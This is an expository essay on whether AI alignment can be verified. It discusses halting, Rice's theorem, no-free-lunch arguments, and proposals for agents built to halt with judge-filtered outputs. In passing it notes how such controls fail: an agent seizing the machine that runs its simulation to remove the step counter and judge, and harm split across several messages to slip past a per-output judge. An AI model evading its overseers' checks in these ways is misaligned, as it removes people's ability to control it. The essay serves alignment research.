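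Because every program in the restricted language halts, the language cannot express its own interpreter. If its programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define g(n) as one more than the output of program n on input n. This function is easy to compute in an ordinary language. But no program in the restricted language computes g, because program k would have to output one more than it does on input k. If the restricted language could express its own interpreter, it could compute g by running program n on input n and adding 1.

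An agent written in this language therefore cannot run every rewrite to completion, though it can run any rewrite for a number of steps fixed in advance. The language excludes little in practice, since it can express any computation that takes at most 2^(2^n) steps on inputs of length n.

Even if every program in a language is guaranteed to halt, other properties of those programs can still be undecidable. The restricted language can express the feature from Lu's proof about teachers, which is 1 for n if a given program halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This feature is 0 for every n exactly when the given program never halts, so no general method can determine which programs in the language always output 0. If there were only finitely many possible inputs, we could find out by running the program in the language on all of them.

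Real machines have finite memory. If a machine has n bits of state, including its code, it can be in at most 2^n states. Without outside input, each state determines the next, so within 2^n steps the machine either halts or returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for 2^n steps, and the counter needs only about n more bits of memory. This also works if the machine modifies its own code, because the code is part of the state.

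This method takes too long for all but tiny machines. With 80 bits, it would take 2^80 steps, or about 1.2 × 10^24, which is two weeks at 10^18 steps per second. With 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, it would take about 2 × 10^90 steps, or more than 10^64 years at the same speed.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that each finite machine is decidable, but argues that a self-modifying agent needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. It cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that no program can decide for every first-order formula whether it holds in all finite structures. A halting run leaves a finite record, so for any program we can write a formula that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts.

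This objection matters only if the agent can keep acquiring memory. On fixed hardware, all its rewrites stay within the same 2^n states. Even if the hardware grows, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all formulas, and leaves open a proof of one safety property for machines of every size. The paper's point about time is stronger. Chess has finitely many positions, but there are about 10^44 by the paper's estimate, too many to check one by one.

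### How much the limits matter in practice

Yampolskiy uses Rice's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against agents that improve by searching through possible programs. Rice's theorem implies that the agent cannot test an arbitrary program for a property such as high intelligence. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorem makes it infeasible to search all possible designs for a mind, since nothing is known that would narrow the search. He concedes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem with Rice's theorem. The no-free-lunch argument can be answered in a similar way, because designers usually know something about which programs are likely to work. Even if they knew nothing, the theorem would imply only that all search methods do equally well on average.

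Yampolskiy also objects, without relying on either theorem, that if one version of an agent is better at chess and another at poker, someone has to decide how much each game matters before calling either an improvement. He does not claim to have settled whether lasting self-improvement is possible, and he thinks current systems are probably very far from any upper limit.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class the no-free-lunch theorem as a limit on induction, which is reasoning from limited data, and Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction. They acknowledge that free lunches exist when problems have more structure. They derive the "unverifiability" of software and intelligent agents from Rice's theorem, and conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

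If this conclusion is meant to apply to every individual system, it rests on the same swap of "every" and "some". A better reason to doubt absolute guarantees, unrelated to Rice's theorem, is that a proof is about a formal model of the agent. The real hardware may behave differently from the model, or the formal definition of safety may leave something out.

Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues that general impossibility results often don't matter because the real universe is a special case, far more orderly than a random one. For example, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is computationally hard, but living things use proteins that fold reliably. Similarly, people can choose programs that do halt, or consider only computations of fewer than a quadrillion steps. The article acknowledges that some such limits, such as the second law of thermodynamics,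 do apply in the real world.

Arbital also points out that human brains work, and that a no-free-lunch theorem ruling out machine intelligence in general would rule out human intelligence too. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, which credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the Arbital article, adds that even an AI that produced a brilliant scientific paper every few minutes would be compatible with the theorem.

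These replies work well against claims about what agents can do, but less well against claims about what people can verify. Nobody has verified a human brain, so its success is no evidence that a capable agent will be easy to check. Developers could restrict themselves to programs that provably halt, but when they train a neural network or let an agent write its own successor, they usually select for performance rather than provable halting.

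### Agents built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose making this choice when the agent is designed. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many agents can be built from these, and all of them have the property. For example, a feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always halts, and it still halts if more layers are added. If its inputs have L bits, one could in principle check its outputs on all 2^L inputs.

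Filtering the outputs takes less work. Melo and colleagues assume a judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge approves. This works for any model that halts, provided the judge halts too. The system checks each output as it comes, so nobody has to predict what the model will do, but writing the judge is the hard part.

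Loops can break these guarantees. A language model stops after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is finished may never stop. Some methods for improving reasoning make this worse by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its reasoning. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several, such as when two harmless-looking messages each reveal half of a password.

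Melo and colleagues suggest guaranteeing halting with a step counter for the whole agent, or with an internal parameter that forces the model into a final state after a limited number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a time penalty from the agent's utility that grows until it outweighs any possible reward. This gives a weaker guarantee than a counter, because an imperfect agent may not stop even when stopping is its best choice.

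Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. As the restricted language shows, this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also limited, as it is for their neural networks. They acknowledge that an agent that halts may still be misaligned, and that checking its alignment may take too long to be practical.

### Keeping a rewriting agent within the verified class

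A step counter can stop an agent even if the agent rewrites all of its own code. The fixed program in Lu's simulation can run the agent, including every rewrite, for at most a set number of steps, and it can pass each output through a judge. The guarantee holds as long as the agent cannot change the simulating program, but an agent that gains control of the machine running the simulation could remove both the counter and the judge.

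For properties that a counter and a judge do not cover, one can restrict which rewrites are allowed. If the first version has the property and every permitted edit preserves it, every later version has it too. Like any rule that requires proof, this excludes some good rewrites. Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety applies only to particular code, so someone has to redo it after each rewrite. He suspects that this is easier for slightly modified code than for a new program.

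An agent doesn't need a method that can check every possible change to itself. It only needs one that never approves a bad change, so it can keep its current version whenever it fails to find a proof in time. This answers the objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the check must come before the change, and that no algorithm can check every possible change in advance. The paper also warns that an agent that starts running a new version before the check finishes is acting without certification. The agent can avoid this by running the old version until then, but slow checks will delay each improvement.
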